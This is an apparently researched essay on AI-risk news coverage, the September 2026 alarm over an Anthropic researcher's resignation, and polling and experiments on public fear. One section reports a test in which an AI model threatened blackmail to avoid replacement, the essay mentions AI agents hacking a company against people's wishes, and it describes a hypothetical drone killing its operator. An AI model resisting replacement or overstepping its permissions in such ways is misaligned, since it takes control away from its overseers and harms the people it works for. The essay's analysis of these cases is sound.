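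A little arithmetic shows how people can join one while reasoning sensibly. Suppose a danger is as likely to be real as not, and each person's private impression is right 70% of the time. People announce their opinions in turn, and anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced goes with their own impression. The first two people say that the danger is real. The third privately thinks it is not, but has to weigh one impression against two:

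odds that the danger is real = 7/3 × 7/3 × 3/7 = 7/3

The third person puts the probability that the danger is real at 70% and so agrees with the first two, as does everyone afterwards, whatever they privately think. Even the millionth endorsement adds no evidence to what the first two people provided. If the danger were not real, there would still be a 9% chance that both of them had got it wrong (0.3 × 0.3). Real crowds are messier, but the example shows why the size of a public reaction is poor evidence that the warning is true, and why what the first few people knew matters much more.

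### What AI news has been about

At least until late 2024, catastrophe did not dominate AI news, even though drama and dread attract coverage. One reason is that companies give reporters so much else to write about. In *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), Brennen, Howard and Nielsen found that nearly 60% of the British articles they examined were about industry products, announcements or initiatives. About a third of the people quoted came from industry. A product launch is also a sudden, definite event with a famous person on stage, so it satisfies many of the same news values as a disaster.

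Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, studied AI coverage in three leading American newspapers in the year to June 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. Few articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and only five of 208 mentioned a fear of mass job losses. The most common complaint, in 53% of articles, was that AI did not work well enough. Of the articles in which everyone quoted had a stake in the product under discussion, 71% were mainly positive, compared with 12% of those in which nobody quoted had a stake.

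News coverage of AI surged after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Vicsek and colleagues cite studies that found more emphasis on risk after the launch, and one that found coverage was still more positive than negative. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes research on newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil from before and after the launch. The research found both fascination with ChatGPT and unease about where the technology was going, as well as a recurring assumption that AI's advance was inevitable.

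*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) gives the best estimate of how often AI news mentions catastrophe. It covers 42,853 articles about AI from 27 countries, of which 16,312 reported some harm or risk. About 7% of those 16,312 mentioned existential risk, which is just under 3% of all the articles, while 51% mentioned societal risks such as job losses and political deception. The estimate is rough because an AI model sorted the harms into categories, and a manual check found that it had put about 15% of them in a plainly wrong one. Such errors matter more for a small category like existential risk. The sample also leaves out paywalled articles and anything not in English.

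*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, used a different category, failures and limitations of AI systems, and 20% of the American articles that reported harm fell into it. But that category includes both chatbots with weak safeguards and human extinction. Right-leaning American outlets tended to write about extinction and loss of control, while left-leaning ones tended to write about unreliable products.

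Newer studies measure other aspects of AI coverage. The Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) examines the tone of articles about AI in Danish companies. Simon's *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0* counts news stories that mention AI at all, and finds about five times as many as mention climate change.

| Study | Sample | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
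| Brennen, Howard and Nielsen | 760 articles, six British outlets | January–August 2018 | Nearly 60% about industry products or initiatives |
| Vicsek and colleagues | 208 articles, three US newspapers | July 2021–June 2022 | Threat to humanity in only a few |
| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | 16,312 articles reporting harm | January 2022–October 2024 | Existential risk in 7%, societal risks in 51% |
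| Allaham and colleagues, six countries | 12,385 articles reporting harm | January 2022–October 2024 | System failures of all kinds in 20% of US articles |
| Constructive Institute | 498 Danish articles on AI in companies | 2025 | 47% positive, 32% neutral |
| Simon | Over 1,600 English-language outlets | January 2025–June 2026 | AI in about 10% of all stories |

The OECD reports on its incident monitor that AI incidents have received more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI coverage. An OECD working paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, sorts the reports into 14 themes and finds that some have gained attention, some come and go, and others have faded. None of these studies shows how much of the coverage after the July 2026 break-ins was about catastrophe.

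The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) makes the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts from harm AI is already doing, such as environmental damage from data centres and job losses. Between 2022 and 2024, job losses and other societal risks got far more coverage than extinction, so extinction had not displaced them. Environmental harm got less coverage, at under 2% of the articles, but that does not show that extinction displaced it.

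### A blackmailing chatbot and a rogue drone

In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with a system card, a long technical document describing how the company tested it. In one test Claude played an assistant at a fictional company, with instructions to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. It could read emails revealing that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Claude often threatened to expose the affair unless the engineer stopped the replacement. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing its values.

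Anthropic explained in the same passage that it had designed the test to leave Claude only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. When Claude had other options, it strongly preferred milder ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. The BBC's headline was "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed". TechCrunch, a technology news site, wrote in its headline that the model turns to blackmail "when engineers try to take it offline". Neither headline showed that the engineer was fictional or that the testers had supplied the incriminating emails. The BBC did explain in its article that Claude had only two options, but many people read only the headline.

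The headlines left out the conditions, but the behaviour was real. A month later Anthropic reported similar results for models from several other developers. Anthropic had also helped to spread the story. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a January 2026 essay, quoted in Lockwood's notes on the essay, that the company had "broadcasted model behaviors more loudly" when they were especially concerning, and gave blackmail as his example.

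The "rogue drone" story of 2023 was based on much less evidence. At a conference in London that May, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's head of AI testing, described a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone earned points for destroying missile sites. A human operator sometimes told it not to attack, so it killed the operator. When its trainers penalised it for that, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders. The Royal Aeronautical Society, which hosted the conference, published a summary, and news outlets around the world reported that a drone had "killed" its operator in an Air Force test.

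The Air Force denied that it had run any such simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment. He added that the Air Force would not need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. His scenario reflected an old concern in AI safety, that a system rewarded for one thing will remove whatever gets in the way. But a thought experiment shows only that somebody can imagine an outcome, and the story was newsworthy because people believed a machine had actually done it. Reporters were relying on a respectable society's summary of a senior officer's words, so the mistake did not start with them, but they could have asked the Air Force before publishing.

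### September 2026

Jacob Coxon, who had spent about three years training AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on X on Tuesday 8 September. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. CNN's Anderson Cooper interviewed him the same day.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend (alignment), then publicly agreed with him. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes Hubinger's personal estimate that the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade is above 10%. Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees were more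 concerned.

By Wednesday Coxon's post had more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The Associated Press article *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported that his posts had reached over 100 million people overnight. That overstates the audience, because one person can account for several views. National Public Radio covered the resignation that day, as did PBS News Hour in *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026). Paul Christiano, whose 2019 essay was an early source for the phrase "warning shot", joined OpenAI's board and wrote that most people could die if companies built superintelligence without more robust alignment.

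A Wall Street Journal report, republished by the Hindustan Times, describes how the subject spread beyond the technology press that week. Members of a Bible study group in Miami asked their minister about AI on Wednesday. On Thursday two parents stopped the congressman Josh Gottheimer at his daughter's hockey game to ask what was going on. The talk-show host Jimmy Kimmel wondered on air why people were not taking the issue more seriously. Views of Wikipedia's page on existential risk from AI rose more than tenfold, to a record. His publisher told Nate Soares, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that he had sold more books on Wednesday than he usually did in a week.

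The Wikipedia record shows that more people looked up the subject that week than after the break-ins in July, but it does not show that they were persuaded. When a counsellor in Detroit sent the CNN interview to her friends, a few agreed, while others thought her "the weird friend". At an event near San Francisco on Thursday, none of about a dozen technology executives took the threat of extinction seriously.

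Amodei kept the story going with a 3,800-word essay that called for slower development. Formosa Deportiva's *Las advertencias de extinción de la IA dominan los titulares*, a Spanish version of a Fox News column, reports that Amodei told Cooper he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed, but thought the chance of disaster was not that high. The columnist noted that the volume of coverage was feeding a sense of crisis, although journalists had little idea how serious the threat was. On 30 September the Los Angeles Times complained that almost every news website and cable show had taken up the story.

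How quickly attention faded is harder to establish, because Simon's count ends in June and the Wikipedia figure covers a single week. The 15 September issue of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* led with Coxon's resignation. Later issues led with talks between the United States and China on 29 September, a White House accord in mid-October, cyberattacks at the end of October, and the American midterm elections on 10 November. A specialist newsletter covers AI whatever the public is reading, so this sequence shows that other AI stories replaced the resignation, but not whether interest in AI fell.

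A report by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, is a more suggestive case. It concluded that development at Anthropic was already running very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls the report the most influential new evidence behind that autumn's warnings, but notes that it came out on 5 November, when the midterms dominated the news. The report was based on eleven weeks of research inside the company, with the most important data redacted. It offered more to examine than Coxon's post, but much less that a television interviewer could ask a guest about.

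### Why earlier warnings had not spread

Others had already delivered Coxon's message. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views on X, by Lichtenberg's account. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million views in its first two days. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support ways of slowing development.

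One explanation is that the July break-ins had made the danger easier to picture. When a National Public Radio host asked what had changed, Huo pointed to OpenAI's agents, which had hacked another company and apparently knew that people did not want them to (*Anthropic researcher resigns amid AI safety concerns*). This fits an availability cascade, since listeners now had an example to think of. But the employees' letter, which had many more names on it, also followed the OpenAI break-in and drew nothing like the same reaction, so the break-ins may have been necessary but were not enough.

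Lichtenberg puts more weight on public anger about data centres, which polls suggest had turned into majority opposition in February and March 2026. People who already resented the industry were more willing to believe the worst about it. This anger cannot be the whole explanation either. Daniel Roher's documentary *The AI Doc* came out in March, when the mood had already changed, but he told the Wall Street Journal that he had expected it to have a bigger impact. Friends and relatives started calling him to ask about the risks in September.

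The response from Coxon's colleagues probably made more difference. When Leike left OpenAI, people could treat his complaint as one side of a dispute with his employer. Coxon's central claim was about what the people building AI believe, and senior people still at Anthropic confirmed it within a day. The story also gave reporters one obvious person to interview, which a letter with a thousand signatures does not. It had a sentence that anyone could repeat, and people needed no technical knowledge to wonder why anyone would build something they thought might kill everyone.

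A vivid account of how the catastrophe would happen proved unnecessary. *Public Media vs. P(dystopia)* (Zuckerman, 2026) describes how Coxon struggled when asked on the New York Times podcast *The Daily* how AI could wipe out humanity. He admitted it was "a tough question" and suggested that a future model might hack a military drone. Slovic's work makes it less surprising that a vivid account wasn't needed, because people can dread something they cannot control without knowing how it would kill them.

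Chance may also have mattered. Lichtenberg notes that cascades often start for arbitrary reasons, such as which accounts share a post first. With only one warning that drew wide attention and four or five comparable ones that stayed small, nobody can separate these causes with much confidence. The comparison does show that the size of the alarm did not match the size of the event. The break-ins did real damage in July, but the strongest public reaction was to a person, about seven weeks later.

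### The charge that doom sells

Some critics thought the warnings were a form of advertising. Axios reported that many people read Hubinger's post as either a terrible blunder or deliberate "fear marketing", weeks before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion. Serazio (2026), who teaches communication at Boston College, makes a milder case in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. He accepts that the risks may be real. But he argues that investors have put enormous sums into AI and need to believe it is extraordinarily powerful, and that a technology able to end civilisation can surely handle routine tasks such as answering emails.

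Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, is much harsher. He argues that talk of doom exaggerates what the software can do, prepares the way for laws that protect the largest companies, and lets executives distance themselves from their own decisions. He also blames the press, because the story let it chase clicks without challenging anyone powerful. Bode is persuasive about news outlets' incentives but less so about Coxon. He accuses Coxon of claiming that software has become sentient, but no such claim appears in the posts that other reporters quote. He also emphasizes Coxon's four months at Anthropic and leaves out more than two years at OpenAI.

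Alex Kantrowitz replied in his newsletter, Big Technology, that if the warnings were marketing, they were "a massive failure", because politicians were using them to call for hearings and pauses when the companies needed to grow faster to justify their valuations. He conceded that speaking out may bring book deals, podcast appearances and jobs with campaign groups, but he did not think this made the warnings false. He was still skeptical of the forecasts and called their percentages guesswork.

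Kantrowitz's reply weakens the claim that the companies planned the alarm, but it does not address Serazio's argument that the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to. That argument is difficult to test, because almost any statement that AI is powerful would count as part of the sales pitch. Anthropic's share sale is the closest thing to a test, and the result is unclear. Nolan reported that the company hoped to list as early as mid-October, and the Center for AI Safety's newsletter put the listing in late November. The alarm therefore did not stop the sale, though it may have affected the timing or the price.

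Allies of the Trump administration and the technology industry suggested that safety non-profits had helped to plan Coxon's exit to win favourable regulation. Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that he had consulted people who had left AI companies for similar reasons, but that the decision was his own and nobody could have manufactured such a response. Kuran and Sunstein's account is compatible with both claims. Campaigners can try to start a cascade, but most attempts fail, and their involvement is weak evidence about whether the danger is real.

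In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), a frequent critic of the AI industry, separates the parts of Coxon's claim more carefully than most of the coverage did. He thinks Coxon's three years in the laboratories put him in a good position to describe what his colleagues believe, but do not qualify him to predict human extinction. Marcus complains that the media rarely make this distinction.

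## What the public fears and how much it matters to them

Headlines about AI polls tend to conflate three things: how worried people are, how AI ranks against other issues (its salience), and how willing people are to act, for example by voting for a candidate who promises restrictions. Several pollsters surveyed people within two weeks of the September 2026 alarm, so their polls allow a rough test of all three.

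### Which dangers worry people

YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult US citizens between 31 March and 2 April, five months before the alarm. It found that 18% were very concerned that AI would cause "the end of the human race on Earth", 27% were somewhat concerned and 18% were not sure.

Other harms worried people much more than extinction did. The share who were very concerned was 63% for misleading deepfakes, 57% for a decline of human oversight in decision-making and 45% for the replacement of human jobs. Of the fifteen other harms on the list, AI reinforcing society's biases worried the fewest people, but 37% were still very concerned about it, about twice the share for extinction. News coverage up to late 2024 had a similar balance, although that doesn't show that the coverage caused the worry.

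The result for human oversight suggests that more people fear losing control of AI than the answers to the extinction question indicate. People may find "the end of the human race" hard to take seriously but still dislike the idea of machines making decisions that nobody checks.

Americans also expect AI to affect society more than their own lives. In the same survey, 61% thought it would affect society a lot, but only 19% thought it would affect their own lives a lot. Negative effects on society were expected by 46%, and negative effects on themselves by 28%. Nearly two-thirds (64%) thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in the United States, but only 36% of people with jobs were very or somewhat concerned that they would lose their own job, hours or pay because of it. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports Gallup's finding that 27% of workers worry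 that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year.

### How wording changes the number

Politico commissioned the most widely quoted poll of the autumn from the London research firm Public First, which questioned 2,064 US adults online between 13 and 15 September, the week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk of that and 26% a moderate risk. Politico added the three groups together and reported that 63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day. Common Dreams described the same result as fear in its headline, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*.

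The headline's "could" is a fair summary of the answers, but "fear" goes further than the question, which asked about risk. People can see a moderate risk of a house fire, and insure against it, without being afraid. The same data would also support accurate headlines saying that 37% see at least a significant risk, or that about one in six think extinction is almost certain.

Pollsters had earlier asked about extinction in other ways. In an October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll, 53% of Americans thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity.

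| Poll | Date | What people said about AI destroying humanity | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov | October 2025 | It is likely | 53% |
| YouGov | 31 March–2 April 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned about it | 45% |
| YouGov | 31 March–2 April 2026 | Very concerned about it | 18% |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | At least a moderate risk | 63% |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | At least a significant risk | 37% |
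| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | Almost certain | 17% |

These poll results can't be compared to show how the alarm changed opinion, because the pollsters variously asked about a feeling, a probability and the size of a risk. Comparing the 45% from April with the 63% from September would suggest a rise of 18 points, while comparing the 53% who called extinction likely in 2025 with the 37% who saw at least a significant risk in September would suggest a fall of 16 points.

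Someone can give different answers to these questions without changing their view of the risk. A person who shared Evan Hubinger's estimate of above 10% within a decade, and thought the chance was not much higher over a longer period, would probably not call extinction likely, so they would not be among the 53%. They would very probably call it a significant risk, which would put them among the 63%.

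The "not sure" option also affects the share of people counted as concerned. Excluding those who chose it in April raises that share from 45% to about 54% (45 out of 83), even though no one's opinion has changed.

### How far opinion moved in September

The most comparable poll questions from before and after the alarm are about the speed of AI development. In YouGov's *Plus polling on AI, military spending, nuclear energy, and nuclear weapons* (2026), a poll of 1,559 adult citizens for the Economist on 25–27 July, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research institute NORC, asked a very similar question in a poll released in October, and 64% said "too fast", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

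This pair of polls doesn't show that the alarm made many more people want AI to slow down, even after adjusting for people without an opinion. About 11% of YouGov's respondents chose none of the three speeds, compared with about 1% of AP-NORC's. Among those who did choose one, 71% said "too quickly" in July and 65% said "too fast" in October.

The comparison is still weak. The two pollsters recruit people differently, and each poll has a margin of error of roughly three to four points, so the difference between them would have to exceed about five points (√(3.3² + 4²) ≈ 5.2) before chance became an unlikely explanation. A modest rise could therefore have gone undetected. The July poll also came a few days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, so it may already include some reaction to that. And a question about speed doesn't measure how strongly people feel,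 so someone who thought AI was moving too fast in July and had become much more worried by October would have given the same answer both times.

Attitudes toward AI had been getting worse well before September. Semafor reports that nearly four in ten Americans told Bentley University and Gallup in 2026 that AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Among adults under 30, nearly half said so. The rise followed two years of improving attitudes. Pollsters asked the same question both times, so this rise is more trustworthy than any comparison between the extinction polls.

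There is some evidence that the September warnings added to the trend. YouGov headlined its Economist poll of 18–21 September *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), and after the same warnings it published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. The warnings probably increased worry somewhat, but about half of Americans had told YouGov a year earlier that AI was likely to destroy humanity, so many people had already considered the idea.

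### Liberals became more worried and conservatives did not

In 2023, 45% of conservatives and 42% of liberals were concerned about AI ending humanity. By 2026, after three years of progress in AI and warnings about it, 61% of liberals were concerned, while the figure for conservatives was almost unchanged at 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

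Party loyalty is the most obvious explanation. Many people take their views on unfamiliar subjects from politicians they trust. President Trump has opposed slowing AI down, arguing that China would gain an advantage, while Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator, proposed a ban on superintelligence in September. AP-NORC found that 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. Liberals who distrust the president may have become more willing to believe the worst of an industry he supports.

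Resentment of data centres may have helped the September warnings to spread, and it may also have contributed to the partisan gap. In an Associated Press poll quoted by Common Dreams, about two-thirds of Democrats and about four in ten Republicans were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment. The share of Democrats was about half in 2025. The YouGov series cannot be used to test either explanation. Some people may also have changed which party they identify with since 2023, which would affect the figures even if nobody's view of AI had changed.

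Many conservatives are concerned about AI, even though the line for them is flat. In the Politico poll, 17% of people who voted for Trump in 2024 and 17% of those who voted for Kamala Harris thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Among Trump voters, 61% saw at least a moderate risk of this, compared with 72% of Harris voters. The Blaze, a conservative outlet, reported that both sides have the same fear, which is roughly right about extinction.

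The two sides differ more about how urgent the problem is and what to do about it. Among Harris voters, 58% supported a pause in AI development. Trump voters were closely divided, with 44% supporting a pause and 40% wanting development to continue, so the president's position does not have solid support among his own voters. In the Economist/YouGov poll a few days later, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

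The partisan gap may have widened during the alarm. In July, 68% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of 12 points. In AP-NORC's October poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said so, a gap of about 25 points. The polls come from different organisations, so the change may not be real. If it is, the warnings persuaded some Democrats while some Republicans moved the other way, and the national figure barely changed because the two shifts cancelled out.

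### Where AI ranks among other problems

Every month Gallup asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country, without giving them a list. In Gallup's *Consumption Habits* (2026), which covers January to July, 1% named advances in computers and technology in April, and fewer than 0.5% did in each of the other six months. In July, that was fewer than about six of the 1,200 people surveyed. By comparison, 28% named the government or poor leadership and 12% named immigration. Gallup finished its July interviews two days before OpenAI's disclosure, so these figures show how little AI was on people's minds before the summer's events.

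A figure that low does not prove that people don't care. Gallup has to put each answer into a category, and someone who fears that AI will take their job may simply say "unemployment". Most people also name only one or two problems, so they may leave out others that they consider serious. Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026) shows how much difference this makes, because Pew asked whether particular issues were "a very big problem" in April, the same month that Gallup asked its open question.

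| Issue, April 2026 | A very big problem (Pew, prompted) | Most important problem (Gallup, unprompted) |
|---|---|---|
| Affordability of healthcare | 73% | 3% |
| Federal budget deficit | 64% | 2% |
| Drug addiction | 55% | Under 0.5% |
| Gun violence | 49% | Under 0.5% |
| Illegal immigration (Gallup: immigration) | 38% | 11% |

About half the country thought drug addiction and gun violence were very big problems, but almost nobody named them first. Fewer people called immigration a very big problem, yet many more named it unprompted. As with drugs and guns, many people say they are worried about AI when asked, but very few bring it up themselves.

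People express more concern about AI when pollsters include it in a list of issues. In a January survey of 8,559 people by Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic polling firm, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen more than any other over the previous year. In Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026), a survey of 5,062 adults from 28 September to 4 October, half were very concerned about AI's role in the economy. About as many were very concerned about people being unable to find jobs (48%), but far more were very concerned about petrol and energy prices (74%), food and consumer goods (73%), healthcare (69%) and housing (66%).

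In polls about the midterm elections of 3 November, AI's ranking again depended on whether voters were given a list of issues. Kauno diena's *JAV kadencijos vidurio rinkimai*, a Lithuanian newspaper's guide to the campaign, reports that AI regulation was among the leading influences on voters in a September poll by Emerson College, where the war with Iran came first. It also reports a Pew survey that asked voters to say in their own words what they wanted candidates to talk about. Economic problems came first with 29% and ethics in government second with 9%, so AI had at most 9%, and possibly far less.

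Prices remained the public's main concern after the alarm. YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026) reports that inflation, the top issue for four years, reached record importance in a poll from 2–5 October, less than four weeks after Coxon resigned. Rowland's *Poll* describes a survey from 5–7 October in which 2,527 registered voters picked their top three issues from a list of 21. Inflation was among the three for 46%, up from 41% in August. The economy, healthcare and the Iran war led Gallup's pre-election survey, according to Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026). Half of the 1,057 registered voters in that survey called the economy extremely important to their vote, and half said the same of healthcare, according to UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections*.

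These surveys make it hard to argue that AI displaced the cost of living as a concern for voters, though they record what voters expected to matter and not what decided their votes. Karlyn Bowman, a scholar of public opinion at the American Enterprise Institute, told Rowland that everyone feels rising prices, whereas people don't think about something as abstract as government debt in their daily lives. She wasn't talking about AI, but the same applies to it. People have no reminder of the risk of human extinction as regular as the price of petrol, which was 34% higher than a year earlier and which drivers saw every time they filled up.

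An event can bring an issue to public attention if it changes enough lives. AP-NORC's *2026* (2025), a December survey of 1,146 adults, asked people to list up to five problems they wanted the government to work on in the coming year. Only 2% had mentioned abortion or women's rights in 2020, before the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in June 2022. The share was still 16% in December 2024 but had dropped to 4% a year later. The ruling changed the law for millions of women, and candidates talked about it often during the 2024 election. The warnings of September 2026 changed nothing in most people's daily lives, so there is less reason to expect them to stay on people's minds.

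### What worried people are willing to do

The best evidence that the alarm changed behaviour comes from Britain. In September the polling firm Opinium found that almost one in four adults had stopped using AI or were using it less because of warnings that it could threaten humanity, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. Around a third of those aged 18 to 34 had done so. Most of them had cut down, and few had stopped completely.

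People are poor judges of how much they use a technology, and mentioning the warnings in a question makes them more likely to say that the warnings influenced them. Usage records from chatbot companies would be a better test. Even if the answers are accurate, using a chatbot less often is a small sacrifice for the user and puts no direct pressure on a government.

Opinium also found that 69% of British adults wanted more regulation of AI and 6% wanted less. Thirty-seven percent supported pausing development of the most powerful systems until there are stronger safeguards, and another 18% wanted development to stop altogether. In the United States, the Politico poll found that 48% supported a pause, 31% opposed it and 22% were unsure.

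Support for regulation was also high before the alarm. In YouGov's April survey, 75% of Americans wanted AI to be more regulated, including 48% who wanted it to be much more regulated. It is also easy to tell a pollster that there should be more rules when the question doesn't mention their drawbacks. AP-NORC came a little closer to measuring trade-offs by asking about several goals. About eight in ten adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. But respondents could call every goal important, so the poll doesn't show which they would give up.

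Voting on the issue is harder still, because neither party is clearly more trusted on it. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI, and nearly two in ten trusted both equally. Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party would handle it better. A voter who wants to punish politicians for ignoring AI has no obvious alternative to vote for. That could change if one party adopted the cause, and the partisan gap in worry gives Democrats more reason to do so. So far, though, a voter's fear of AI doesn't reliably predict their vote.

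Some people also think there is nothing they can do. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving lorries. He also mentioned the killer robots of the *Terminator* films, then added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

Voters can see what harm a data centre might do and know which local or state officials can refuse it, neither of which is true of human extinction. In the Associated Press poll that Common Dreams quotes, about 60% supported limits on new data centres, with little difference between the parties, and many worried about the effect on water supplies and electricity prices. Data centres became prominent in several major races before the midterms.

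## What experiments show about fear and framing

Polls taken before and after an alarming event can show that opinion changed, but not whether news coverage caused the change. Between July and October 2026, Americans also faced rising prices and a midterm campaign, and each pollster questioned different people. To measure the effect of the coverage, researchers would need to know what the same public would have thought at the time without it.

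*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of 89 people before and after they attended a talk and discussion at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimates and none raised them. Outside news is unlikely to explain such a large change in so short a time, so the discussion probably did persuade some people. But attendees had chosen to come, some may have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted, and there was no comparison group that attended a different talk.

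In a randomised experiment, researchers randomly assign some people to read an alarming article and others, the comparison group, to read something else or nothing. The groups are alike on average in age, politics and earlier fears, and they live through the same news, so the difference between their answers estimates the article's effect. Chance still adds some error, but if each group has 3,000 people and about two-thirds of them give a particular answer, chance alone will rarely produce a gap of more than about 2.4 percentage points. Experiments are less realistic than ordinary news reading, because participants read what researchers pay them to read and usually don't see anyone argue with it.

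### Fear and the belief that something can be done

A fear appeal is a message that tries to frighten people into following its advice, such as a warning about lung cancer that urges smokers to quit. Witte (1992), in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals*, proposed the extended parallel process model to explain why some of these messages fail. In this model, people first judge how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems serious, they become frightened and ask themselves whether they could follow the advice and whether it would help. People who answer yes to both try to control the danger, in this case by quitting smoking. The others try to control their fear instead. According to ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, they deny the risk or distance themselves from it emotionally.

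A warning that AI could kill everyone describes an enormous threat but gives most people nothing obvious to do about it. The Minnesota truck driver told the Associated Press that he could do nothing to control AI, and in Witte's model that belief leads people to avoid a subject.

The model has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, a frightening message without a remedy backfires. In the weak version, it just works less well than one with a remedy. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, tested both by combining the results of 127 articles, which covered 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. They measured the effect of fear appeals on attitudes, intentions and behaviour as a standardised difference:

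d = (average with the fear appeal − average in the comparison group) / standard deviation

The effect was modest but consistent, averaging d = 0.29. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical person who saw the fear appeal scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group, where no effect would mean 50%.

Fear appeals worked better when they told people that they could act and that acting would help, which supports the weak version. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which the appeals backfired, which is evidence against the strong version. The appeals also worked better when they stressed how severe the danger was and how exposed the audience was to it, when they recommended a one-time action, and when the audience included more women. Very frightening messages did no worse than moderately frightening ones.

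Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, reached a less favourable conclusion from much less data. They included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour, and they found six. In those experiments, a threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31). The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the larger analysis combined behaviour with attitudes and intentions. A frightening message may change attitudes and intentions even without offering a remedy, but it may change behaviour only when it offers one.

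Most of this research is about health. The Association for Psychological Science's *Do Scare Tactics Work?*, a summary of an earlier version of the large analysis, lists topics such as flossing, condom use, smoking and drug abuse. Applying the results to political demands is an inference, and a doubtful one, because a vaccinated person is protected whatever the neighbours do, but a person who writes to a senator about AI gains nothing unless many others write too and the senator responds. On the other hand, writing one letter or casting one vote is the kind of single act that fear appeals are better at prompting.

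### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harm

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments, with 10,800 people in total, that tested the common complaint that talk of existential risk distracts people from the harm AI does now. The first (February 2024) had 3,000 American participants, the second (May) had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third (June) had 4,800 Americans.

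Participants in three groups read five headlines with their opening lines. One group's headlines were about existential risks, another's were about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and the third's were about benefits. A control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone between newspapers would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how serious they would be.

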